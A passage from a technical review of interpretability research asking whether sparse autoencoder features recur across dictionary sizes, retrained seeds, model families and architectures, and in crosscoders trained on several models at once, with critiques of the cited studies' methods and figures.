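The stitching results are consistent with the recovery principle. If small dictionaries contain only the most common features, larger ones should have latents that the small ones lack, which is what Leask and colleagues found.

The real disagreement is whether larger dictionaries contain more latents that combine features, as Leask and colleagues expect, or break those combinations into atoms, as Peng and colleagues expect. It may stem from the SAEs that Leask and colleagues used. Their GPT-2 dictionaries used about 43 latents per token at every size from 3,072 to 98,304 latents, and the sparsity penalty on ReLU SAEs favors one "blue square" latent over separate "blue" and "square" latents at any size. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, so combining features helps it little once its limit allows enough latents per token. Training meta-SAEs on large TopK dictionaries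 with different limits would test this explanation. If Peng and colleagues are right, the meta-SAEs should find the latents harder to decompose as the limit rises.

Raising the limit on active latents may make features less likely to recur, though. In GPT-2 and Pythia, TopK SAEs with more active latents agreed less between seeds. Similarly, when Peng and colleagues raised the limit from 32 to 128 in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary, the share of directions with matches in all larger dictionaries fell from 72.6% to 58.7%.

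Latents could also persist across dictionary sizes without representing atoms. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes SAEs trained on points around a circle. Their loss kept falling slightly as the number of latents covering the circle rose from 4 to 8 to 24. If many features are like this, a larger dictionary may use its extra latents for finer divisions rather than rarer features. With 24 evenly spaced latents, each of the original four would still have a match within 7.5 degrees and so would count as persistent. Exclusive matching would reject all four, because each would have several candidates. The exclusive rule lowered Peng and colleagues' results across training sets by only a point or two, so such crowding seems rare at 16,384 latents, though it could still occur in larger dictionaries.

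The evidence fits a common core of features that survive changes in dictionary size and training data, along with rarer features that often don't. It doesn't establish that the core features are atomic. The theory doesn't predict how many features should match, so match rates of 30% and 70% would both count in its favour, and a rare feature that fails to recur doesn't count against it.

The core may also be smaller in generative language models. Peng and colleagues studied embeddings, which summarize a whole text, while the GPT-2 and Pythia dictionaries describe activations at individual tokens. Many of the unstable latents in GPT-2 responded to fragments of words, and such fragments may matter less in a summary of a passage. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next.

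## Do copies of a model trained from different seeds share features?

Retraining the model itself from another seed, with the same architecture and text, is about the smallest change one can make to a model. The proportion of features the two models share is therefore a rough upper limit on the proportion that will survive larger changes.

### Neurons in five copies of GPT-2

Knowing how far the neurons of two such copies agree helps when comparing their dictionaries. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their seed. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one copy, found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four.

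A high correlation could arise even if neurons had no special status, because a layer has thousands of them to choose from. Gurnee and colleagues therefore mixed the neurons of each layer with a random matrix, which acts roughly like a rotation, and looked for the best match among the mixtures. Their score is the excess correlation:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{m=1}^{4} \left( \max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{(m)} \right)$$

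Here $\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation of neuron *i* with neuron *j* of copy *m*, and $\bar{\rho}_{ij}^{(m)}$ is its correlation with a random mixture. If a neuron's best match averages 0.80 among neurons and 0.25 among mixtures, its excess is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they say there is no principled cutoff.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 passed, or about 1.3%. The share was 4.2% in the small GPT-2 and 1.3% in Pythia-160M. Most of these universal neurons had a clear meaning, such as words starting with a particular letter, the token after a comma, or medical text. They were usually silent and occasionally very active, as you'd expect of neurons that each detect one thing. The other neurons' inputs roughly followed a bell curve, as a sum of many unrelated influences would.

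This could be because each copy mixes the same features into its neurons in a different way, or because the copies have different features. Comparing neurons alone can't show which explanation is right, but comparing dictionaries might.

### Features in two one-layer transformers

Bricken and colleagues had already tried this on the pair of one-layer transformers described earlier. They took a dictionary of 4,096 latents from each transformer and matched every latent in the first dictionary to the latent in the second whose activations correlated with it most. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the transformers' 512 neurons in the same way.

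The dictionaries clearly agree better than the neurons, but the gap of 0.26 probably overstates the difference. Each latent had 4,096 possible matches, while each neuron had only 512. Gurnee and colleagues subtracted a baseline, but Bricken and colleagues didn't. Latents for single tokens can also match because both models process the same text, as the experiments with random weights suggest.

A more important comparison would use a second dictionary for the *first* transformer, trained on different tokens, but it is missing. If its latents also had a median correlation of about 0.72 with those of the first dictionary, changing the model's seed would have had almost no effect on the correlation. A median of 0.95 would mean that the two transformers differ a good deal. For the latents that match poorly, Bricken and colleagues leave open whether the dictionaries split the same features differently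 or the models learned different ones.

"Towards Monosemanticity" treats similarity between two seeds as the most minimal form of universality, and also compares its features with earlier findings. Its dictionaries contain latents for base64 code, hexadecimal numbers and text in capitals, which the same researchers had earlier found as neurons in one-layer models with a different activation function. The paper found no counterpart to the emotion neurons that other researchers had reported in a model of images and text. These are informal comparisons of examples, so they don't show how common such matches are.

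### Do matched features have the same effect?

Two latents can fire on the same tokens and still push their models towards different predictions. This is fairly easy to check in a one-layer transformer, where each latent has logit weights that measure how much it raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. Bricken and colleagues correlated these weights for matched latents and found that they often differed. The two latents for Arabic script had an activation correlation of 0.91 but a logit weight correlation of only 0.23.

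The most extreme pair fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, where the next token is a full stop. The two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights were negatively correlated. Both latents still strongly raise the score of the full stop. The negative correlation comes from the other tokens, whose weights are small and look like noise.

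Noise can hide such an agreement. Suppose two latents both give the full stop a weight of 5 in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and their weights on the other tokens are unrelated, with a typical size of 0.1. The full stop contributes 25 to each latent's sum of squares and the other tokens contribute about 500, so the correlation between the two sets of weights is about 25/525, or 0.05.

Bricken and colleagues therefore counted only the weights that mattered in real text. For latent *i* at token $t_j$, they multiplied the activation by the logit weight of the token that actually came next:

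$$\text{attribution}_i(j) = f_i(t_j)\, v_{i,\,t_{j+1}}$$

Correlations between these attributions closely tracked the activation correlations, so latents that fired together in the two models usually helped to predict the same tokens. Some of this agreement is expected, because the activation is a factor in the attribution. The test is still meaningful, because two latents that fired together but helped to predict different tokens would have had a low attribution correlation. The test would be harder to run on a deeper model, where later layers can change a latent's effect before it reaches the output.

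### One model's dictionary on another's activations

Activation correlation avoids the problem that two models use different coordinates. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, addresses it directly by testing whether a dictionary trained on one model works on another. The models were nine copies of Pythia-70M with different seeds, plus copies of a toy transformer with about 104,000 parameters that tracks nested brackets.

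The procedure for Pythia has four steps:

1. Train an SAE on the residual stream of seed 1.
2. Run another seed on the same text and pass its activations through seed 1's SAE.
3. Fit the Procrustes rotation that best maps the other seed's activations onto seed 1's, using one batch of text.
4. Rotate the other seed's activations and pass them through the same SAE again.

McCann repeated this at seven points in the residual stream. The ranges below cover the averages at different points, except in the second row, which covers individual pairs of toy models:

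| Measure | Without rotation | With rotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explained variance, Pythia-70M | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Explained variance, toy model, independent seeds | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |
| Activation correlation, Pythia-70M | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Latents with a correlation above 0.5, Pythia-70M | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

Without the rotation, explained variance on Pythia was negative from layer 2 onward. A negative value means the SAE does worse than always predicting the average activation. This happens easily when the coordinates are wrong. For example, if the SAE's output is as far from the average as the true activation but unrelated to it, the squared error is twice the variance, which gives an explained variance of −1.

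### Why agreement up to rotation is still agreement

A rotation preserves lengths and angles. If **e** is an encoder direction in one model and **x** an activation, then rotating both by *R* leaves the score unchanged:

$$(R\mathbf{e}) \cdot (R\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{x}$$

Every latent would therefore fire on the same tokens as before, and with the same strength. Two features at right angles would stay at right angles, and months arranged in a circle would still form a circle. Similarly, two maps can show the same town even if "up" means north on one and another direction on the other.

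Nothing in training obviously forces two copies to have the same orientation either. The starting weights are random, and the earlier thought experiment about word embeddings also applies to rotations of the residual stream.

If two copies differ by an exact rotation, they have the same features in the strong sense, one for one, and a researcher can transfer every label from one copy to the other after fitting the rotation *R*. How close do the Pythia copies come to this?

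### What the recovery shows

The jump in explained variance, the main result, is weaker evidence for shared features than it looks. McCann also passed Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations through the toy model's SAEs. The SAEs explained 94% to 98% of the noise's variance, compared with 97.6% to 99.0% for rotated activations from the other copies in the main experiment.

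McCann uses the noise to show how badly an unrotated copy does. The noise also shows that an SAE can reconstruct almost any input that varies along the right directions by the right amounts, whether or not the input contains features. A rotation that only aligned the high-variance directions of two copies might therefore recover most of the explained variance. Fitting the rotation to mismatched text, so that token 500 in one model is paired with a different token in the other, would show how much of the recovery depends on shared content.

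The activation correlations are better evidence because they measure whether each latent fires on the same tokens in both copies. The rotation raises them from almost nothing to between 0.25 and 0.44 on Pythia, and from 0.03–0.51 to 0.27–0.74 on the toy model, so it does align a lot of shared content. But if the copies differed only by a rotation, the correlations would be 1. McCann acknowledges that a smaller part of the difference isn't a rotation, but I wouldn't call that part small given these figures.

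These correlations don't conflict with the 0.72 that Bricken and colleagues found, because the two studies made different comparisons. Bricken and colleagues matched each latent to the best of 4,096 in a separately trained dictionary, while McCann used one dictionary and compared each latent with itself on two sets of activations. If the second model represents a feature slightly differently, another latent might match it better, but McCann's comparison wouldn't count that match. McCann's dictionary was also trained on only 65,536 tokens, compared with hundreds of millions or billions in most of the studies above, and poorly trained latents may be especially sensitive to small errors in the rotation.

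### Decoder cosines that are too high

McCann also trained a separate SAE on each Pythia copy and compared their decoder directions without applying any rotation. At the intermediate layers, at least 99% of latents had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the cosine similarity of the best match averaged 0.91 to 0.93. McCann concludes that the decoders of different copies match, while their encoders read from rotated coordinates.

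This is very hard to reconcile with the rotation. The fitted rotations were so large that a direction and its rotated version had an average cosine of 0.0006. If seed 2's version of a feature is seed 1's version rotated by *R*, the two should be nearly perpendicular. Choosing the best match among 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions would raise the cosine by chance to about 0.18, not 0.91.

Each SAE reconstructs its own model's activations, so its decoder's output must be in the same coordinates as its encoder's input. If the learned features rotate from one copy to the next, their decoder directions must rotate too, so separating the encoder from the decoder doesn't remove the rotation.

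The most obvious explanation for the matches is a shared starting point, which can produce them regardless of what the models have learned. If training then moved the latents in unrelated ways, each would need to keep a cosine of about 0.96 with its starting direction to end at about 0.92 with its partner. That is plausible after training on so few tokens, since Korznikov and colleagues found that decoder directions need to move very little. Brzozowski and Chung also traced the apparent stability of archetypal SAEs to a shared starting point.

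McCann doesn't state how the SAEs were initialized or whether they shared a seed. Counting the matched latents that have the same index would be an easy way to check whether they did. If the SAEs did share their starting weights, retraining them with different seeds should lower the raw cosines to about 0.2. Testing for recurrence would require the cosines between the decoders after rotation, from SAEs that started independently and trained for much longer.

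If the cosines of 0.91 result from the SAEs' shared initialization, they are not evidence about the models. The rotation result would still be valid, because that experiment uses only one SAE at a time. McCann also describes high decoder cosines as the standard evidence for universality and cites Bricken and colleagues, among others. But Bricken and colleagues' median of 0.72 is a correlation between activations, and Lan and colleagues also matched features by activation correlation.

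### Is the rotation random?

McCann offers two pieces of evidence for the claim, mentioned earlier, that the rotation is indistinguishable from a random one (with every orientation equally likely). The first is the size of *R*, measured by its distance from the identity matrix (the rotation that does nothing):

$$\lVert R - I \rVert_F = \sqrt{2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)}$$

The trace, tr(*R*), is the sum of the diagonal entries and is close to zero for a random rotation, so with *d* = 512 the distance should be about √1024, or 32. The average over 56 combinations of model pair and layer was 31.99. The eigenvalues of *R*, which describe the angles it rotates by, are also spread out just as they would be for random rotations.

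A matrix with no randomness can also pass both tests. For example, the matrix that shifts each coordinate to the next, and the last to the first, has a trace of exactly zero and evenly spaced eigenvalues. McCann separately rules out simple reorderings of the coordinates, but the same shift along a different set of axes would pass all three tests. A stronger test would check whether the rotations for different pairs of copies are unrelated to each other.

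Whether the rotation is truly random matters little for feature recurrence. Any large rotation makes raw cosines between two models useless, and researchers can undo any rotation once they have fitted it.

This is the work of one independent researcher on small models. In the forum post *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann asks for scrutiny of the randomness claim in particular and notes that nobody has tested the account on models with 10 billion parameters or more. The code is public, and the whole study ran in about nine hours on one consumer graphics card, so others can check it without much computing power.

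### Using features across copies

If two copies differ mainly by a rotation, a steering vector from one should fail in the other unless it is rotated first. McCann built three steering vectors on seed 1 of Pythia (for sentiment, names, and large versus small numbers) and added them to other seeds without rotating them. The vectors changed the other models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed seed 1's.

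McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the experiment measured KL divergence, which gives the size of a change in predictions and not its direction. The result shows that an unrotated vector disrupts another copy, not that it reverses the intended effect. Rotating the vectors first is the natural next experiment, and the forum post predicts an improvement from doing so.

The toy model offers some support for the general idea. In one set of copies, McCann froze the input and output weights at the same values, which aligned part of each copy's coordinates with the others'. A steering vector for bracket depth, which the shared output weights read directly, then worked almost equally well in every copy without rotation.

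Copies that share features may also divide the work differently among their components. McCann removed ten components of the toy model one at a time and compared the resulting damage across copies. The correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.69. These estimates are rough because they rest on ten components, but they are well below the near-perfect agreement expected from identical circuits. Similarly, the group networks of Chughtai and colleagues followed a common method but differed in the details.

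### Evidence from BERT

BERT, an older language model trained to fill in missing words, provides independent evidence that each copy of a model uses its own coordinates. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) describes an attempt to match the layers of two BERT models with different seeds by correlating their weights. With the raw weights, the matching looked random. When the researchers first translated the weights into scores over the models' shared vocabulary, most layers matched the same layer in the other model. The shared vocabulary makes the weights comparable, much as shared tokens make activations comparable in activation correlation.

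It is less clear whether a rotation is enough to translate between BERT copies. *All Roads Lead to Rome* (2023) compared several kinds of invertible map between them, and an invertible neural network, which can bend a space as well as rotate it, worked best. More flexible maps have an advantage in any such comparison, so this doesn't prove that the true relation is curved. In the same experiments, early layers were more consistent across seeds than deep ones, and fine-tuning made the copies differ more. So a rotation that works well for one layer of a freshly trained model may work less well deeper in the network or after further training.

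## Do models of different sizes, families and architectures share features?

Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions and Gemma-2-9B has 3,584, so a rotation can't map one onto the other as it can with two copies of Pythia-70M. Researchers who compare models with different numbers of dimensions usually train a dictionary on each and match the latents by when they fire. The two most detailed comparisons of this kind, both from 2024, are by Lan and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues in *Towards Universality*. Their largest models have 9 billion and 2.8 billion parameters respectively, which is small by current standards.

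### Pairing latents and discarding pairs

Lan and colleagues compare two dictionaries in five steps:

1. Run both models on the same web text (30,000 tokens for Pythia, 22,500 for Gemma).
2. Pair each latent in the smaller model's dictionary with the latent in the other dictionary whose activations correlate with it most.
3. Discard pairs that look unreliable.
4. Compare how the decoder vectors of the remaining latents are arranged in each model.
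5. Shuffle the pairs, repeat the comparison, and check how often a random pairing scores as high.

The third step removes most of the pairs. It keeps a pair only if the two latents have a word in common among their five strongest tokens and none of those tokens is punctuation, a space or padding. Lan and colleagues also drop pairs with a correlation below 0.1 and pairs in which several latents share a partner. For layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M, 8,170 of 32,768 pairs passed the token filter, and 4,796 (15%) were also one-to-one. Across the main experiments, 10% to 30% of pairs remained.

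These percentages don't estimate how many features the models share. The filters remove good matches, such as two latents that both fire on commas. The 30,000-token sample is also small, so a latent that fires 50 times per million tokens would fire in it only once or twice. But a correlation just above 0.1 and one shared word are weak evidence that two latents represent the same thing.

### Two measures of arrangement

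Let row *i* of a matrix *A* be the decoder vector of a latent in the first model, and row *i* of *B* the decoder vector of its partner. SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) first reduces each matrix to its *k* main directions of variation:

$$A = U_A S_A V_A^\top, \qquad B = U_B S_B V_B^\top$$

Here $U_{A,k}$ and $U_{B,k}$ are the first *k* columns of $U_A$ and $U_B$. SVCCA then finds the weighted combinations of those columns that correlate best across the pairs:

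$$\rho_1 = \max_{\mathbf{w},\,\mathbf{z}} \; \mathrm{corr}(U_{A,k}\mathbf{w},\; U_{B,k}\mathbf{z})$$

It repeats the search for combinations uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the score is the average of the correlations.

RSA (representational similarity analysis) compares distances. It lists the distance between every two latents in the first model and between their partners in the second, and calculates the rank correlation between the lists:

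$$\mathrm{RSA} = \mathrm{Spearman}_{\,i<j}\big(\lVert \mathbf{a}_i - \mathbf{a}_j \rVert,\; \lVert \mathbf{b}_i - \mathbf{b}_j \rVert\big)$$

Rotating one of the spaces changes neither score, but stretching one along an axis can change the RSA score while leaving the SVCCA score the same. Suppose one model has four vectors of equal length pointing north, east, south and west, and the other has the same vectors stretched threefold along the east–west axis. SVCCA with *k* = 2 gives a perfect score of 1, but RSA gives 0 because the north and south vectors go from being one of the two most distant pairs to the closest pair.

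### Scores for related models

| Models | Layers | SVCCA | RSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version | 12 and 12 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | 11 and 21 | 0.70 | 0.195 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B | 25 and 25 | 0.30 | not reported |

For Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, random pairings averaged 0.009 on SVCCA and 0.0004 on RSA, so chance can't explain the scores. A shared SAE seed can't easily explain them either, because the two models have different widths. The Llama comparison kept only 7% of pairs, whose activations had an average correlation of 0.66.

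In both Pythia and Gemma, middle layers matched best with other middle layers. Late layers scored lower, and the first layer never passed the significance test. Lan and colleagues suggest that early layers have few distinct concepts to compare and that late layers are too specialized.

The random scores suggest that SVCCA compared little more than one main direction in each space, so even a score of 0.70 may cover very little of the two spaces. Two unrelated lists of *n* numbers have an average correlation of about 0.8/√*n*, ignoring the sign. That gives 0.05 for 228 latents and 0.16 for 24, and Lan and colleagues' random pairings averaged 0.05 and 0.15. If SVCCA had kept ten directions per model, the random scores would have been nearly 0.2 and about 0.6.

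This would also explain why the scores are so sensitive to the choice of pairs. For layer 2 of Pythia-70M and layer 3 of Pythia-160M, removing pairs that shared a partner raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. For two SAEs trained on a one-layer model from different seeds, removing latents for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing latents for seven random tokens did not change the score.

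RSA uses all the dimensions, and its scores are much lower. They probably understate the similarity, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular and so nearly the same distance apart. Small chance differences determine how those distances rank, which pulls the score towards zero even if the same latents are close together in both models.

### Groups of related concepts

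RSA should work better on latents that really are related, and sometimes it does. Lan and colleagues used GPT-4 to write lists of keywords for several topics, then selected the pairs of latents whose most strongly activating tokens included a keyword. The Pythia columns compare layer 3 of Pythia-70M with layer 5 of Pythia-160M, and the Gemma columns compare layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B with layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B.

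| Group | Pythia pairs | Pythia SVCCA | Pythia RSA | Gemma pairs | Gemma SVCCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 228 | 0.46 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 105 | 0.54 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 51 | 0.30 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 21 | 0.39 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 36 | 0.66 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 35 | 0.60 |

Month names had the highest RSA score in Pythia, at 0.76. That fits the earlier finding that several models arrange the months in a circle.

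The result for the countries category was not significant in Gemma (*p* = 0.07), although it was in Pythia. The Gemma test may have had too little data, because countries had only 21 pairs. The nature category had a lower score but reached significance because it had 51. The result for countries therefore isn't good evidence that the two Gemma models arrange countries differently.

The group names also describe their contents only loosely. The list of emotions includes "free" and "kind", and in Pythia-70M as many of the 24 "emotion" latents respond to "free" as to "pain".

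The control with a randomized Pythia-70M makes it unlikely that shared text alone produces these similarities, but Lan and colleagues compared only closely related models. The models in each pair were trained by the same organization and used the same tokenizer. The scores also have no clear ceiling, because two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds scored 0.94 in the one-layer test and 0.376 on Pythia-70M. The evidence supports a limited form of weak recurrence, in which a minority of latents in the middle layers of related models fire on the same words and are arranged more similarly than chance would predict.

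### A transformer and a state-space model

Unlike Lan and colleagues, Wang and colleagues measured a ceiling for cross-model similarity. They scored each latent in Pythia-160M by its highest activation correlation with any latent in Mamba-130M. They then repeated the measurement with a second Pythia trained from another seed, and with a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia. Bricken and colleagues' study of two one-layer transformers lacked this last comparison.

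| Setting | Mamba | Second Pythia | Same Pythia, second set of SAEs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Dictionaries twice as large | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| Twice the sparsity penalty | 0.720 | 0.766 | 0.833 |
| TopK SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

In the main experiment, retraining the SAEs lowers the average correlation from 1 to 0.806. Retraining the model as well lowers it by another 0.081, and switching architectures lowers it by a further 0.044. In every setting, retraining the SAEs causes the largest drop. Most of the disagreement between the Pythia and Mamba dictionaries would therefore exist even if the models were identical.

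Individual latents varied widely around the average. More than 55% of Pythia latents had a correlation above 0.7 with some Mamba latent, and more than 25% had one above 0.95. For over 60% of Pythia latents, the correlation with the best match in Mamba was within 0.05 of the correlation with the best match in the second Pythia. Neurons had much lower correlations, averaging 0.291, and fewer than 15% exceeded 0.4.

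Wang and colleagues also compared Pythia's latents with a random SAE that had as many latents as the Mamba SAE and the same sparsity. The average correlation was very unlikely to exceed 0.196. This control rules out chance matches among hundreds of thousands of candidates, but not matches that come from the text. A stricter control would train SAEs on a Mamba model with random weights, since those SAEs could still learn latents for individual tokens. The strongest matches between Pythia and Mamba are mostly latents of this kind.

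The comparison may understate the effect of architecture, because Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so each Pythia latent has twice as many possible partners in Mamba as in the second Pythia. The results also depend on which model the latents come from. Starting from Mamba instead of Pythia raises the average from 0.68 to 0.74, a bigger change than the effect of architecture. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Mamba having a larger share of simple latents.

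Scores were lower for a third architecture, RWKV-169M, which combines elements of transformers and recurrent networks. They averaged 0.61 starting from Pythia and 0.49 starting from RWKV. In an earlier version of the study, Wang and colleagues say SAE training might explain RWKV's lower scores.

### Simple and complex features

To test whether simple features match better, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each latent's complexity from its ten strongest examples. A latent for a single token scored 1, and one for a high-level pattern, such as return statements in code, scored 4. Correlations fell as complexity rose, both between Pythia and Mamba and between the two Pythia models.

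The Pythia and Mamba latents for the phrase "more or less" have a correlation of 0.83. Another pair has a correlation of only 0.36. Its Pythia latent fires on kinds of intellectual work, such as "Treatise" and "Biography", and its Mamba latent fires on words related to books, videos and events. These two latents clearly overlap in theme, but it's hard to say whether they represent the same feature. Most latents with a correlation below about 0.2 had no discernible meaning.

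A low correlation could mean that Mamba lacks the feature, that both models have it but respond most strongly to different examples, or that the latent is noise. Comparing the Mamba score with the score for the second Pythia model helps, because a feature's complexity should lower both. Even so, Wang and colleagues couldn't identify any feature specific to one architecture.

Matched latents appear at similar relative depths. A latent at layer 6 of Pythia's 12 layers most often has its best match near layer 12 of Mamba's 24. The matches are therefore less likely to be coincidental, because the matching rule doesn't favour any particular layer.

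### The same task with different machinery

Wang and colleagues also compared how the two architectures complete a repeated sequence, a behaviour called induction. If "Mrs Potts" appears early in a text, a model that later reads "Mrs" should predict "Potts". Transformers do this mainly with two attention heads. The first records at "Potts" that the previous token was "Mrs", and the second attends from the later "Mrs" back to that record.

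Mamba has no attention heads, so Wang and colleagues searched for the parts of its running state that carry the information. They ran Mamba on a repeated sequence and on a copy with the equivalent of "Potts" changed. They inserted one internal state from the altered run into the original run and measured how far the correct token's score fell. Replacing the state at layer 17 lowered the score by 8 to 10 points, while replacing the state at layer 20 lowered it by at most 2. Most other layers had little effect.

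The information entered layer 17's state one token after "Potts". Altering the input to the state at that token lowered the score by 9 to 17 points, while altering it at "Potts" itself did almost nothing. A local operation that mixes each token with the few before it combines "Mrs" and "Potts" at that later position.

Both architectures store a token together with its predecessor and retrieve it when the predecessor appears again, but they store it in different places. The comparison is qualitative and isn't based on matched SAE latents, so it adds evidence of a shared algorithm but not of a shared dictionary.

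### Models with different tokenizers

Neither study compares models with different tokenizers. Pythia and Mamba were also trained on the same dataset, the Pile, so their similarity may come as much from the shared data as from any tendency of language models to learn the same features.

Aligning the tokens of two models with different tokenizers can lose information. For example, one tokenizer might split "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", and the other into "unbel" and "ievable". A researcher could use each latent's strongest activation within the word, but this would not distinguish a latent for the prefix from one for the whole word. Lan and colleagues tried pairing latents by meaning alone, which worked for some examples but not consistently.

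Whether features match across models can depend on the matching rule. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares latents that respond to single tokens in different models. None matched on the exact written form of their tokens, but 24% matched on meaning.

The problem doesn't arise between models that represent a whole text or image as one vector, because each input is a single unit for both. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) trains a TopK SAE on each of several such models and checks whether an input has the same ten nearest neighbours in two models. The neighbours usually matched more closely in the sparse activations than in the original vectors, especially between models that process different kinds of input. However, two models can represent the same inputs as similar without having matching latents.

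### Differences between model families

Comparisons between families often rely on public SAEs, which vary widely in quality. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) measured how well these SAEs reconstruct activations at the last token of a prompt. The scores were 0.90 to 0.96 for Gemma, 0.45 to 0.73 for Alibaba's Qwen and 0.26 to 0.55 for Llama. No latent in the Llama dictionaries responded only to language identity, but these dictionaries reconstruct too little to show that the model lacks such features. The study of single-token latents also found a 46-fold difference between SAE families in how common these latents were, compared with a roughly tenfold difference between model sizes within a family.

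Using one SAE recipe for every model removes much of this problem, but large differences remain. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained similar TopK SAEs on several families and measured how many latents each model reuses across human languages. Gemma reused 87% to 96%, Llama only 4% to 6%, and Qwen 11% to 62%, depending on the layer. If these figures reflect real differences between the models, one Gemma latent for a concept might correspond to several Llama latents, one for each language, and one-to-one matching would miss most of them. Training a single dictionary on several models at once, as *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) does, avoids the need to match separate dictionaries.

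The properties that make a latent reproducible may carry over between model families better than the latents themselves. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses six statistics to predict whether a latent will reappear when the SAE is retrained. None of the statistics depends on the model's width, and a classifier fitted on one model also worked on larger models and on another family.

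## Can one dictionary describe several models?

Researchers can avoid the ordinary variation between separately trained SAEs by training a single dictionary on several models at once. Each latent then has the same index in every model, so researchers don't have to match latents across dictionaries. But the training objective may cause some of the sharing between models.

### The crosscoder

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed the crosscoder, an SAE that has one list of latents but a separate encoder and decoder for each model or layer it covers. Suppose models A and B read the same token and have activations $\mathbf{x}^A$ and $\mathbf{x}^B$. The crosscoder computes

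$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e^A\mathbf{x}^A + W_e^B\mathbf{x}^B + \mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^m = W_d^m\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d^m$$

and training lowers

$$\sum_{m} \lVert \mathbf{x}^m - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left( \lVert \mathbf{d}_i^A \rVert + \lVert \mathbf{d}_i^B \rVert \right)$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i^m$ is the decoder vector of latent *i* in model *m*. These vectors can have any length, and their relative length shows which model a latent describes:

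$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i^B \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i^A \rVert + \lVert \mathbf{d}_i^B \rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means the latent contributes equally to both reconstructions. A value near 0 means it contributes only to A's, and a value near 1 only to B's. The two vectors can point in unrelated directions, so the models don't need the same coordinates or even the same width.

The penalty adds the lengths of the two vectors instead of joining them into one long vector and taking its length. Suppose a latent has length 1 in model A. Giving it length 0.1 in model B adds 0.1 to the summed length but only 0.005 to the length of the combined vector. The summed penalty therefore pushes small contributions to zero, which creates latents that belong to only one model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that penalizing the combined length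 produces no such latents.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. When they compared the lengths of each latent's decoder vectors in the two models, the latents fell into three clear groups. Between 4,000 and 5,000 were exclusive to each model, and the two models shared the other 99%. Nearly all the shared latents had similar decoder directions in both models, but a few thousand had unrelated or even opposed ones. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses the concepts behind these few thousand latents in a new way.

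Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size, and sorted the layers into four groups by which latents they shared. The early layers of all three models formed one group and the late layers another. The middle layers of the smallest model were grouped separately from those of the two larger models, which suggests that larger models develop new representations there. Lindsey and colleagues describe these results as very preliminary. Lan and colleagues, however, found that middle layers matched best across sizes. The two results may be compatible, because Lan and colleagues scored only the pairs of latents that passed their filters.

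### Latents that belong to one model

Most of the exclusive latents in the Sonnet crosscoder had no obvious meaning. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents in smaller models of the same kind fired about ten times as often as shared ones, often in unrelated contexts. They counted a latent as exclusive if its relative length was below 0.05 or above 0.95.

Competition for places in the dictionary is one proposed explanation for why latents exclusive to one model can mix unrelated features. Suppose that each time a latent fires, it lowers the squared error by 5 and adds 2 to the penalty for each model it contributes to. A latent shared by two models then lowers the total loss by 6, and an exclusive one lowers it by 3. If places are scarce, an exclusive latent has to fire more than twice as often as a shared one to get a place, and it can do so by covering several unrelated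 features.

Artificial data support this explanation. Exclusive latents fired about as often as shared ones with 4,096 latents for 450 true features, but more often with 1,024 latents for 700 features. But the arithmetic directly accounts for only a factor of two, so most of the tenfold difference in real models would have to come from latents that merge features.

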